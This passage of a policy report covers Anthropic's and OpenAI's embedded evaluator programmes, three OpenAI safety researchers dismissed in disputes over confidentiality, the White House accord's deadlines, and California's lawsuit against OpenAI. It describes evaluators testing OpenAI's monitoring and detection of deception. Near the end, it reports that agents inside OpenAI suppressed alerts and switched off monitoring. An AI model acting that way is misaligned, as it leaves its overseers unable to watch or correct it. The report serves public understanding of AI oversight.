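Anthropic was the first to announce terms. On 15 October 2026, it said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and it mentioned both Amodei's pledge and the accord. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic has three levels of access, and only METR has the highest. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, has the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

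OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors, with office space and company computers | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
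| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Advance approval of the employees it may speak to freely |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo is limited mainly in what it can learn from talking to OpenAI employees. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with them. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

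The other three assessors have narrower jobs. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for bad behaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed, and expects to test the company's monitoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

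Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such work, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time.

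By these terms, Anthropic has come close to keeping its promise with one evaluator, and OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, reaches the same conclusion about OpenAI in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though he was glad to see credible assessors doing valuable work there. He also noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as a way to meet the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI had loosened its promise of computing power for safety research in much the same way in 2024. The accord may therefore have made it easier for OpenAI to settle for less than Altman had offered.

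Outside pressure probably affected the terms. A few days before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The day before the announcement, METR publicly asked developers for private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about redactions. Anthropic then gave up any veto over METR's findings. But a person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the company had recently become more open in negotiations, so it may have been about to do so anyway.

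ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* claims OpenAI admitted that political pressure had forced it to act. The passage it quotes shows only that OpenAI linked the programme to the accord. Mowshowitz thinks nobody was forcing the company.

Both companies still choose who examines them. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which suggests some independence but also shows how close an assessor and its subject can become. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may not achieve much if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions. The first reports from inside OpenAI should show what the assessors found, but it will take longer to see whether OpenAI changes a training run in response.

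### Three dismissed researchers

Shortly after the accord, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research. In a public letter, they urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. They also warned that their dismissal was discouraging former colleagues from speaking up.

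All three disputed OpenAI's reasons. Balesni said OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She wrote that she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to revoke it.

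OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with the researchers raising safety concerns. Its statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. According to KJZZ, the company told NPR that the three had broken its rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluation group. It also said it agreed with the recommendations in their letter.

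Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published the evidence and the researchers say they haven't seen it. Both accounts could be partly true. A company has to protect secrets, and somebody who works closely with evaluators is more likely to break a confidentiality rule by accident or out of conviction. Whoever is right, other employees will be careful what they tell METR if they believe Korbak lost his job for talking to it, and embedded evaluators will learn less.

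Later events give each side some support. Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but in November OpenAI named METR as one of its four assessors. The three had also worried that OpenAI would retreat from its promise on evaluators. When the terms came out, Korbak called Altman's phrase about employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" and said the company was quietly abandoning it.

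### Deadlines for the accord

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when members of Trump's AI task force met representatives of the six companies. CNA (2026) reports what the White House said they had agreed:

| Date | Milestone |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
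| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Dates make a pledge easier to check, as the Seoul deadline did for safety frameworks. But the auditors are due a month before the standards, so they may have little to audit against at first. The board review is only an aim. The December deadline will be a weaker test of Anthropic and OpenAI, which already had outside evaluators, than of the other four companies. When the Associated Press asked in October how the signatories would follow through, Google pointed to a general statement by its chief executive, and Meta pointed to its updated safety standards and changes to its board's governance. Nvidia and SpaceXAI did not reply.

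The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes the best case for the accord. It argues that companies can adapt their controls as AI changes, without waiting for legislators, and can hire expert auditors without a government licensing scheme. If something goes wrong, an auditor's record could also help a court distinguish recklessness from an accident. The institute also sees gaps, since the accord would not bind a new company that never signed it, and nobody has decided who judges whether a company's controls are "robust".

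Critics doubt that the companies will police themselves. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster". David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that the accord was "no substitute for hard law" when new generations of models arrive within weeks of each other. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the FTC, pointed out that the accord lacks the specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports that even the voluntary commitments of 2023 had included. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, warned that companies could unduly pressure the evaluators they hire.

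Responsible Care supports the critics on one point, since auditing chemical companies' management systems did not detectably cut their emissions. The accord's auditors will likewise check whether controls operate as intended. They could do better by also counting how often agents get into systems they should not enter, which would be closer to measuring emissions directly.

The accord could also help delay legislation, as industry pledges sometimes do. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended the White House meeting, had called for voluntary commitments while other members of Congress proposed mandatory safeguards. But legislators have continued to work on AI rules. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that Illinois now requires safety audits, that California has created a process to validate AI auditors, and that a bill before Congress, the FRONTIER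 Act, includes many of the accord's principles. It also warns that the signatories' plan to meet regularly and set standards may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development, and the banks in the climate alliance also faced antitrust risk.

### Promises as evidence of deception

A company that breaks a voluntary promise may have broken the law if it misled people about what it was doing. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, which the Cato Institute suggests could give the accord some force. But the agency would have to show that a company's claims were misleading, which is difficult when the company promised only "robust" controls. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which is meant to keep the United States ahead in AI. He may be reluctant to punish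 companies over an accord that the president presents as a success.

On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from what he considers its risky practices. CBS News reports that, according to Bonta, OpenAI had assured the public it tested its models under strict controls and with constant oversight.

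OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI company had found. It said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments. These steps don't address Bonta's main charge, which concerns what OpenAI knew and said before the attack.

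If Bonta wins, companies will have more to lose by breaking a public promise about safety, whether or not customers or journalists are paying attention. Companies may respond by promising less, as they may already be doing under California's law on safety frameworks.

Developers may also disclose less. Bonta's complaint draws on OpenAI's own announcement in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A competitor that discovers something similar could conclude that publishing it would only help a prosecutor. Staying silent is also legally risky, because California already requires the largest developers to report serious safety incidents to the state. But those reports go to officials, and a company could keep quiet about a discovery that doesn't count as a serious incident.
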